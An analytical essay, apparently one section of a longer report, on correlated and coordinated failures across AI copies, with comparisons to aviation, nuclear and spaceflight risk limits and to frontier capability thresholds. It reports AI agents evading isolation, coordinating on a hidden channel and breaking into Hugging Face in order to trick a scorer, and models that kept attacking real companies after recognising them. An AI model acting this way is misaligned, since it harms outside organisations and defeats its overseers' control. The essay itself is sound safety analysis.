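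A shared supplier can cause failures at several companies at once, as well as across one company's systems. Suppose that four developers each have a 5% yearly chance of a break-in during testing. If their risks are independent, the chance that all four have one in the same year is 1 in 160,000. If the whole risk comes from a single tester's mistake that affects all four, the chance is 1 in 20. Each developer's company total is 5% in both cases, so reading the four totals separately would not reveal the difference.

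Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the open connection led to failures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Models also responded differently when they had access to real systems. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but talked itself out of it, while an internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. Google's model also stopped when it realised that it had entered real companies' systems. The shared fault therefore gave every model the same opportunity, but the weights influenced how each responded, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases.

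Irregular argues that the disclosures all refer to one underlying issue, from a single evaluation scenario, and are "not materially separate incidents". But "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," says Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Anthropic's cases also count against Irregular's description, since they came from three different scenarios and only one involved the duplicated company name.

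The right way to count depends on the purpose. It makes sense to count one mistake when estimating how often a tester leaves a connection open, just as it made sense to count Anthropic's four runs against one company as one incident. Adding up the harm means counting every organisation a model broke into. The beta-factor model requires both numbers, since β depends on how many failures came from each cause.

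### Shared design: different models with the same mistakes

Models from competing developers usually have different weights and run on different servers. They may still fail together because their developers made similar design choices, such as which architecture (the structure of the network), training data and training methods to use. Two studies have looked for shared failures in models' wrong answers to test questions.

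Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

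When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33% and 13%. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

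On the Hugging Face questions, after allowing for other factors, models agreed about 7 percentage points more when they shared a developer and about 8 points more when they shared an architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Buying from several suppliers may therefore give less protection as models improve.

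Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They first calculated how much two models would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, will both be right on 81% of questions. The researchers then computed

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

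A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure also uses the probability that a model gives to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if their top choices differ. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

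Kim and colleagues also simulated how such similarity affects a job market. Up to 20 firms each ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. If all 20 used one model with one ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may not all be error, but it is far more than the 0.3% expected from independent random rankings.

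The same effect weakens safeguards that use one model to check another. Suppose an agent takes a harmful step in 1 of 1,000 tasks and a monitoring model misses 1% of harmful steps in general. If the two models' errors are independent, harm gets past both in 1 of 100,000 tasks. If the monitor shares the agent's blind spots and misses 30% of this agent's harmful steps, harm gets past both in 30 of 100,000 tasks. Both studies found a version of this problem in models that grade other models' answers. The graders tended to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, they also gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

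These results are evidence that models share blind spots, but they don't support a particular value of β for accidents. A wrong answer to an exam question harms nobody, and models may give the same wrong answer because the question makes it seem plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to correct. Neither study tested whether different models break rules or help attackers in the same situations, which is the information needed to set a limit on harm.

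### When agents influence each other

In all the cases so far, the copies could have failed together without any contact. Copies can also fail together because they communicate, which is coordination rather than correlation. When failures are merely correlated, a shared cause changes when they happen and how many happen at once, but each copy does only what it could have done alone. With coordination, one copy's actions change the probability that another fails, and the copies may together do something that none could do alone.

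In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity problems and meant to keep most of the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, exchanged messages through an internal system not meant for that purpose, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack it.

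Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the events of July 7 to 13 at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) describes their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents exchanged roughly 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They joined gradually, whereas a purely common cause, such as a faulty server, would more likely have affected them all at the same time. Agents most often said they joined to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

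When agents can communicate, each agent's probability of causing harm differs from what a tester would measure on an isolated agent. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,200 chance of starting an attack by itself. If the agents are isolated, the expected number of attackers is one. If they can communicate, and any attack draws in 700 agents in total, the expected number is about 440, because there is a 63% chance that at least one agent starts an attack. The added risk comes from the connection between the agents, so tests of single instances would not detect it, however many the tester ran.

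The agents also divided the work, with some looking for ways in and others handling communication, and built on each other's discoveries. OpenAI says this let them pool computing power across separate tests and achieve much more than one agent might have alone. A count of harmful runs would not capture that increase, because some runs contributed only a small piece of a larger attack.

Similarities between the agents probably helped their coordination grow. One internal research model drove most of the attack, so many of the agents had the same weights. Many also faced the same obstacle. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had similar habits and were stuck on similar tasks, which gave them similar reasons to look for help.

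Even so, the agents did not all behave alike. Some read the board, concluded the activity was unethical and refused to join. Others argued against particular tactics. One agent hesitated because it thought its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" on the board. Some agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so a limit on the research model's fleet would have covered only some of the attackers.

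### One correction can reach every copy

Shared weights also make faults easier to repair. A developer can replace the weights behind 10,000 instances with a single decision, while a manager whose 10,000 employees have each picked up a different bad habit has to correct them one at a time. On the Sunday after the GPT-4o release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that every conversation receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Tuesday that free users already had the old version back and paying users would follow, according to Neowin.

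A single fix can also reach every model that shares the same infrastructure or weights. Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor's source. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that led the attack, which took every copy under the company's control out of use. A fleet with one common fault may therefore become safer after a single repair than a fleet with thousands of unrelated faults, even if both started with the same expected number of failures.

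The harm a fault causes before it is repaired depends mostly on how soon somebody notices it. In the earlier example, a faulty update caused about 100 failures a day. If the developer takes three days to notice it and one to remove it, there will be about 400 failures, and a faster rollback could prevent at most 100 of them. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within about two days of completing the release, because the change showed up in ordinary conversations. In the Hugging Face attack, the main break-in began on July 11, but OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the attack only the next day. Irregular notified developers of the problem with its tests in late July, more than two months after the earliest of Gemini's break-ins could have been found. A fault that appears only in rare situations could stay in every copy even longer.

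A correction also reaches only the copies that a developer controls, so it cannot repair weights that have been stolen or published for download. And because a correction changes the whole fleet, a mistake in it can cause another common-cause failure. A faulty policy change caused this kind of failure at Google Cloud on June 12, 2025, according to an incident report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The change contained accidental blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the software that read it crashed in every region.

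Releasing changes to a few machines at a time would limit such damage, but it would delay urgent repairs. Variety within a fleet involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, each with its own adjustments, so a fault in one set won't necessarily affect copies on the other two. But three sets give engineers more places to make mistakes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse, and Willison notes that the mixture of hardware added a complication. He quotes Anthropic as saying that its tests did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

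## How aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight chose their units

Proposals for AI risk thresholds often borrow numbers from older industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a US limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic aircraft failures, and a UK limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year on the risk that a nuclear plant kills any given member of the public. The aviation limit covers one kind of failure on one aircraft for one hour, and neither limit caps the total risk from its industry. Anyone who copies the aviation number without knowing what it covers could set a far weaker limit than they intended.

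### One in a billion per flight hour

The aviation limit goes back to Concorde. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that 10% of them came from hazards in the aircraft's own systems. They concluded that such hazards should together cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Later European guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities starts from the same two estimates.

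The British regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. Instead they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10^−6 × 10% ÷ 100 = 10^−9 per flight hour.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all control of the tail. It may have several causes. The FAA calls it catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe conditions have looser limits. One that could kill a small number of people may occur at most about once in 10 million flight hours, and one that might only injure people at most about once in 100,000.

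One in a billion is therefore 100 times stricter than the limit for all of an aircraft's systems together, and 1,000 times stricter than the accident rate the regulators started from, so it is not the risk that aviation accepts.

The FAA also states the requirement in words: a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of one type. The unit here is the whole fleet of that type, so selling more aircraft makes the requirement harder to meet even though the risk per flight hour is unchanged. If a manufacturer sells 4,800 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, together they fly 432 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the hourly limit would be expected to occur 0.43 times, with a 35% chance of occurring at least once. If the aircraft type had 100 such conditions,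 the expected number of catastrophes would be 43.

The FAA does not expect anything like that to happen, and warns that its numbers "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It relies just as much on other rules. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. A manufacturer also cannot show compliance by calculation alone if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era numbers because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have had an acceptable safety record.

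It also warns manufacturers that their calculations often assume that failures are independent. Manufacturers therefore have to look separately for shared causes, such as a fire that damages neighbouring equipment or one maintenance error repeated on several parts.

Even the requirement in words does not cover the whole industry, because the FAA certifies one type at a time. The FAA wants no catastrophic failure condition ever to occur on any airliner to which the rule applies. But if 20 types each had a 5% chance of such an event over their lifetimes, each manufacturer could plausibly argue that it expected none, although the expected number across the industry would be one.

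### The 737 MAX and the fleet-level check

Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA uses a different calculation to decide whether a newly discovered defect needs fixing. It had no formal method for most of these decisions until it issued a handbook in 2011. Before that, the FAA relied on engineering judgment and, very loosely, on the certification guidance. A draft revision, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, gives the formula for a defect that occurs at a constant rate. Expected deaths are the product of:

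- how often the defect occurs per flight hour
- how many hours each aircraft flies per year
- how many aircraft have the defect
- how many years they will keep flying
- the chance that the defect leads to an accident
- the share of people aboard who would die
- the number of people aboard.

The second, third and fourth factors turn a rate into a total for the fleet. The FAA applied the method to the Boeing 737 MAX in December 2018, after a Lion Air flight crashed in October. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down when a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be more than 15 further fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths. The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and already allowed for an emergency directive that reminded pilots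 how to respond.

The committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, which means about one crash every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the estimate as 15.4 accidents over about 45 years, or one every three years. The table below uses 15.4 accidents and 30 years. For simplicity, it also assumes that all 4,800 aircraft fly for the whole period and that each flies 3,000 hours a year.

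| What the estimate covers | Expected fatal accidents |
|---|---|
| One flight hour | 1 in 28 million |
| One aircraft for 30 years | 1 in 312 |
| 387 aircraft for seven months | 0.024 |
| 4,800 aircraft for 30 years | 15.4 |

This defect looks tolerable under the individual-risk guideline in the FAA's draft handbook, but not under the fleet guideline. The individual guideline is 1 in 10 million per flight hour, and the MAX, at 1 in 28 million, would be within it. The fleet guideline is three expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life, and the MAX, with 2,900, would exceed it almost a thousandfold. At the same hourly rate, a fleet could meet both guidelines only if it had five aircraft or fewer.

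The individual guideline prevents the FAA from leaving a few passengers in great danger because their aircraft is rare, while the fleet guideline prevents it from tolerating a small risk per flight that will kill thousands of people because the aircraft is common. The FAA considers both when deciding whether a defect is a safety issue, but calls them guidance, not thresholds that compel action.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying. It expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019, and the fleet was still small, so the expected number of crashes before then was low. The third row of the table applies the FAA's estimate to 387 aircraft, the number in service by March, for the seven months from December to July. That gives a 2.4% chance of a crash and roughly four or five expected deaths. The draft handbook sets a stricter guideline of one expected death for such a period when the aim is to prevent a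 second catastrophic airline accident.

An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing everyone on board. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash by then was about 1%, which suggests that the estimate was too low. The House committee particularly doubted the assumption that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Because the formula multiplies its factors, a failure rate of 10 pilots in 100 would have raised the estimate to about 154 crashes.

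Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft as soon as it had this analysis. He said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents, according to Marco Eagle. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) later found that FAA guidance did not explain how uncertainty in such results should affect decisions. According to HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general also recommended reviewing whether the numerical guidelines still met the FAA's needs, and the FAA agreed.

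### Reactor-years and sites with several reactors

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. These benchmarks apply to accidents at a reactor, while the UK limit that Koessler and colleagues cite applies to a person's yearly risk of death. They report that the UK regulator considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable".

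The difference matters most to people who live near several reactors. If a company builds a second identical reactor beside the first, each can still meet the NRC's benchmarks, but the neighbours' risk roughly doubles. A limit on the neighbours' risk would account for the increase if it covered the whole site. Koessler and colleagues give the UK figure per plant-year, but "plant" can mean one reactor or the whole site. In its principles, the UK regulator applies some targets to a single facility and others to a site.

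Before 2011, analysts usually assessed each reactor as if it were the only one on its site. The Fukushima Daiichi site in Japan had six reactors, three of which were operating when an earthquake and tsunami struck that March. The tsunami knocked out most of the site's backup power, and all three operating reactors melted down. If each reactor's risk of core damage that year had been independent and 1 in 10,000, the chance of core damage in all three would have been 1 in a trillion.

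The reactors also made each other's accidents worse. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers were laying for the other reactors. Hydrogen from reactor 3 travelled through shared ducts and blew up reactor 4's building, even though reactor 4 had no fuel in its core. But sharing equipment also helped, because one surviving generator at reactor 6 let workers cool both reactors 5 and 6.

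After Fukushima, the accident rate also depended on whether one counted melted cores or accidents. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. If we count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five cores had melted in three accidents. That is one melted core per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800. As with Anthropic's break-ins, the right count depends on the purpose.

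Small modular reactors make the problem harder to avoid, because their designers intend to put many on one site. In 2023 the NRC certified a design by the US company NuScale with up to 12 reactors, each producing 50 megawatts, in a shared pool of water. If each reactor just met the benchmark for core damage, the site would average 12 damaged cores every 10,000 years. A single conventional reactor that produces more electricity than all 12 together would be allowed one in the same period. To keep the whole site at that level, each small reactor would have to average no more than one every 120,000 years.

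However, each small reactor contains much less fuel, so damage to one core would probably release less radioactive material. Counting every core equally would overstate the danger of the small reactors, and counting by site would hide how many there are. The NRC compares its benchmark with the risk of a single module, rather than dividing the benchmark by 12. It then asks the designer to analyse accidents that could affect several modules and show that they do not add significantly to the risk. This covers accidents with a common cause but does not cap the number of independent accidents on a site.

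### Rocket launches and satellite constellations

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, and it limits the expected number of casualties per launch, counting both deaths and serious injuries among the public. Until 2016, separate limits of 30 in a million applied to debris, toxic release and blast. A rocket with 40 in a million for debris and zero for the other two could not launch, even though one with 30 in a million for each, or 90 in a million in total, could.

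When the FAA combined the separate hazard limits into a single limit of 1 in 10,000, it rounded up from 90 in a million to 100 because launch risk estimates are too uncertain to justify a second significant digit. The new limit covered the combined risk from all hazards in a launch, but it still applied to each launch separately. At 150 launches a year, each at the limit, the expected number of casualties is one every 67 years. At 1,500 launches a year, it is one every seven years, even though every launch complies.

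Satellites show the same effect on a larger scale. US government guidelines say that a satellite falling back to Earth should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a casualty. A limit per satellite was reasonable when operators launched satellites singly or in small groups, but companies now plan constellations of thousands of satellites that they will replace every few years. If a company has 30,000 satellites and each lasts five years, about 6,000 fall back every year. If each one just meets the limit, the expected number of casualties is 0.6 a year.

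In a 2023 report to Congress, the FAA also estimated 0.6 casualties a year from the large constellations it expected by 2035, which it described as one person injured or killed every two years. The match with the example is partly luck, because the FAA estimated how many fragments would reach the ground instead of assuming that every satellite was at its limit. It expected about 28,000 hazardous fragments a year and attributed most of the risk to SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

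SpaceX rejected the estimate. It argued that its satellites burn up completely, and that the Aerospace Corporation, which did the analysis for the FAA, relied on an old NASA study of a different company's satellites. It added that 325 Starlink satellites had already reentered the atmosphere without anyone finding debris.

SpaceX mainly disputed the risk of each satellite, not the FAA's decision to add the risks up. If nothing reaches the ground, a constellation can grow without endangering anyone. But the 325 satellites are weak evidence for this, because most fragments would land unnoticed in the sea or on empty land. Even if none of the 325 caused a casualty, by the rule of three the risk could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 108 per satellite, far above the limit. In 2024 a 2.5-kilogram piece of a Starlink satellite was found on a farm in Canada, as SpaceX later acknowledged. It came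 from a failed launch, so it may not be typical of planned disposals, but it showed that parts can survive reentry.

A limit on each constellation would depend even more on this kind of evidence. If the 6,000 satellites that fall back each year had to share a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, each could pose a risk of only about 1 in 60 million. No company could confirm this by watching satellites fall, so it would have to rely on physics, such as tests of which materials melt during re-entry.

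### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator would be safer copying the method British regulators used to derive their limit than copying the limit itself. The invented developer's chat product and internal agents run for about 139,000 instance-hours a day, or 51 million a year. With a limit of one in a billion per instance-hour for each kind of catastrophe, the expected number of each kind could reach 0.05 a year. If there were 100 kinds, as aviation regulators assumed, the total could be five a year. That limit would be far too weak for a developer of this size, particularly as an AI catastrophe could kill many more people than an air crash.

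The FAA's practice of keeping both an individual guideline and a fleet guideline also suits AI. A hospital that uses one AI agent needs to know how likely that agent is to fail, while a government needs to know how many failures to expect across all copies of the agent. The 737 MAX shows that a system can do well on one measure and very badly on the other. After an incident, a developer could put the system's current usage into the FAA's formula to estimate the harm to expect before a fix is ready.

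The FAA's handbook also tells engineers to measure exposure in a unit that matches how the failure happens. Metal fatigue usually depends on the number of flights, while other problems depend on flight hours or calendar time. An AI developer could likewise count attempts for jailbreaks, since each attempt is a new chance to get past the safeguards. For an agent that may drift from its instructions during a long job, the developer could count hours. Where a defect only makes an accident worse, the handbook counts only the added deaths. With a jammed emergency exit, for example, it excludes passengers who would have died anyway. This is the same idea as marginal risk, and it needs the same care in choosing the baseline.

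Aircraft are slow and expensive to build, which gives regulators time to anticipate how a fleet will grow. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft in the five months between the two crashes, and the FAA could have known roughly how many to expect. A developer with enough computing power can increase the number of running copies of a model tenfold within a day, so a fleet estimate can be out of date before anyone has reviewed it. A limit on AI fleets would need a ceiling on usage or frequent recalculation.

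AI developers also lack historical data like aviation's, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Airlines log every flight and its duration, and the British regulators had an accident rate to start from. AI developers have no standard way to log exposure. One may report runs, another completions and a third active users, so even a good count of incidents would not give comparable rates.

Deliberate misuse is the hardest risk to fit into these methods. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as the failure of a part whose record engineers can study. When the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk. It instead requires plants to defend against a specified kind of attacker, without estimating how often such an attack would happen.

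Accidental failure rates tend to stay similar from month to month if the design and its use do not change, but misuse rates can jump overnight when somebody publishes a working jailbreak that others can copy. Attackers also look for the weakest deployment, while accidental hazards such as bird strikes do not target the aircraft with the weakest engine. An average over all runs would therefore be a poor measure of the risk from a person who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds.

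## Capability thresholds: one run, many copies or a whole workforce

Because misuse is hard to express as a rate, most developers instead set limits on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and notes that every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds. The number of copies can matter to these thresholds, even though an ability sounds like a fixed property of the weights, because the thresholds describe what somebody could do with the model. That user may be one student or a company's entire research department.

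The table compares thresholds from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is revising its framework, so its wording may soon change.

| Threshold | What the model must make possible | What matters besides the weights |
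|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon | Tools, time, number of runs |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team does without a rare specialist | The team's budget and skills |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI replaces the whole research staff, or AI progress doubles in pace | Price, speed, chips |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Every researcher has the equivalent of a skilled assistant | Enough copies for every researcher |
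| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | One agent outperforms human research scientists, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time | Speed, chips |
| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyberattacks | Attackers cause more expected harm, on a severe scale | Number and skill of attackers |
| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | AI progress has already sped up substantially | Actual use of the model |
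| Google DeepMind, research automation | AI does the work of any team improving AI at Google | All-inclusive cost |

### Helping a novice, replacing a specialist

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers systems that can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them. It concerns the help a person or group gets over a whole project, which might involve hundreds of runs over a year. Testing a single conversation therefore measures only part of what the threshold covers.

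Neither "significantly" nor "help" specifies how many people the model must help. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons does not specify a number either, because it refers to "novice" actors in general. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on version 2, points out that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 1,000 novices tried to make a weapon, the expected number of successes would be 0.1 under the first reading and 1,000 under the second.

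Anthropic stated its assumption about the number of users in May 2025, when it narrowed the security standard for this kind of threshold. It explained that its scenarios involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which a widely shared jailbreak would be more likely to cause than a theft of the weights. The safeguards for a threshold that describes one person's ability therefore depend on a forecast of how many people will have access to unguarded models.

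For novel weapons, Anthropic instead imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do work, from design to dissemination, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. "Otherwise" means in a world where the best available AI models date from 2023. (OpenAI compares its novices with people who have the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares attackers with people who have no generative AI.)

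The model has to replace one specialist, but several instances can do it together. If each instance cost $10 an hour, an invented price, $1 million would keep 50 of them working for 2,000 hours each, and they could criticise each other's designs. Testers who compare one instance with one specialist might find the model inferior even though 50 instances could do the job. But the 50 might share a blind spot, in which case the extra copies would add little.

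Anthropic titles its list of thresholds "Capability or usage threshold", and usage matters most in the threshold for misaligned AI. That threshold covers systems that have some capacity for deception and independent action, that people rely on heavily, and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. If two companies ran identical weights, only the one that let its agents manage the training of their successors might cross the threshold.

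OpenAI includes scale in its definition of High capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI is concerned about a larger volume of attacks, which requires many runs. Its Critical level covers a model that, when equipped with tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* specifies that the model can do this "with the right tools and access", so the designation applies to the equipped system, not to the weights alone.

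Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds come closest to risk thresholds. A model reaches one if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". If that help gives each attacker an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, the additional expected harm is 100 deaths with ten attackers and 10,000 deaths with 1,000 attackers, although the model is equally capable in both cases. Google DeepMind does consider the size of a deployment, but later, when it assesses how much risk remains after safeguards.

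### Replacing a research staff

All three companies have thresholds for models that speed up AI research, because such a model could soon help to produce models that cross every other threshold. The companies set these thresholds at different levels. OpenAI's High level is an impact equivalent to giving each of its researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Demonstrating one excellent assistant doesn't meet this threshold. If the company has 1,000 researchers but can run only 200 assistants at a time, the model's actual impact falls short.

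Anthropic's threshold is met when its "models", in the plural, can substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. (In March 2025, the company had a separate threshold for automating entry-level AI research.) Replacing the whole staff is harder than replacing any one researcher. In a department of 500, an AI system might do each person's job adequately while the other 499 choose the problems and catch its mistakes, but do badly once they have all gone. Copies of one model could also make the same mistakes and approve each other's work.

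To cross Google DeepMind's automation threshold, a model must be able to completely replace "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable. "Any" could mean at least one such team or every such team. If a model could replace a team that tunes training software but not one that invents new architectures, it would cross the threshold only on the first reading.

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer a second way to meet their capability thresholds, based on results. Anthropic's requires the pace of AI progress to double compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, as in Anthropic's example, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is a lower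 bar, since progress also depends on computing power and other things.

OpenAI's equivalent threshold is met when a new generation of model takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. A developer whose pace tripled because of automation would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, calculates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the threshold is met. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 35 months of progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI does not define "generation" or "several months".

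Measuring the overall pace doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic therefore also requires automation to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips. That distinction is hard to draw when a company uses the extra chips to run more AI researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

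Anthropic revised its wording in July 2026 to settle a related case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate because the remaining problems are harder, but AI tools double that rate. The company then advances at its old pace, and the threshold isn't met, even though AI produces half of the progress. Anthropic reasons that the two trends might continue to offset each other, and it wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admits that this has been hard to put into words.

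Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also open to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR, which had extensive access to private data, finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that future models may soon reach its threshold for accelerated progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It said that, as far as it had determined, none of its current models had done so, but admitted that it hadn't always noticed past accelerations immediately.

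### Crossing a threshold without new training

If a threshold refers to a workforce, the developer has to know what the workforce would cost. Suppose the invented developer employs 500 researchers at $500,000 a year each, and ten instances running around the clock do the work of one researcher. Matching one researcher then takes 87,600 instance-hours a year.

| Price per instance-hour | Yearly cost of replacing one researcher | Compared with the human |
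|---|---|---|
| $40 | $3.5 million | 7 times |
| $25 | $2.2 million | 4.4 times |
| $5.70 | $0.5 million | About equal |

At $40, the system is too expensive to meet Anthropic's factor of five. If engineers then write faster software for running the model and the price falls to $25, the same weights meet it. They would not meet Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", until the price fell to about $5.70.

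Safeguards affect the price too. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Adding 20% to the $25 price gives $30, or 5.3 times the cost of a human, so the model would no longer meet Anthropic's factor of five. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether a developer should include such costs. Google DeepMind's term "all-inclusive" suggests that they would count.

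The developer also needs enough chips. Replacing 500 researchers would take 5,000 instances, but it has only 3,000 internal agents, enough to replace 300 people. New chips would make up the difference without changing the model. Anthropic's threshold, under which its models "would be able to" replace the staff, doesn't make clear whether the company must already have the chips or only be able to say what the work would cost. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is clearer. It applies only to a model that the company "has used", and in effect requires that AI progress has already sped up as a result.

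Progress is also limited because some stages of research have to wait for others. OpenAI's example of a fivefold acceleration is a model generation that takes four weeks, which implies 20 weeks in 2024. Suppose 12 weeks went to research and the other 8 to a training run that used every available chip. Even if AI agents did the research instantly, the next generation would take 8 weeks. That is 2.5 times as fast, which is enough for Anthropic's doubling if the gains per generation stay the same, but only half of what OpenAI requires. To get down to four weeks, the company would also have to halve the training time, probably by buying more chips.

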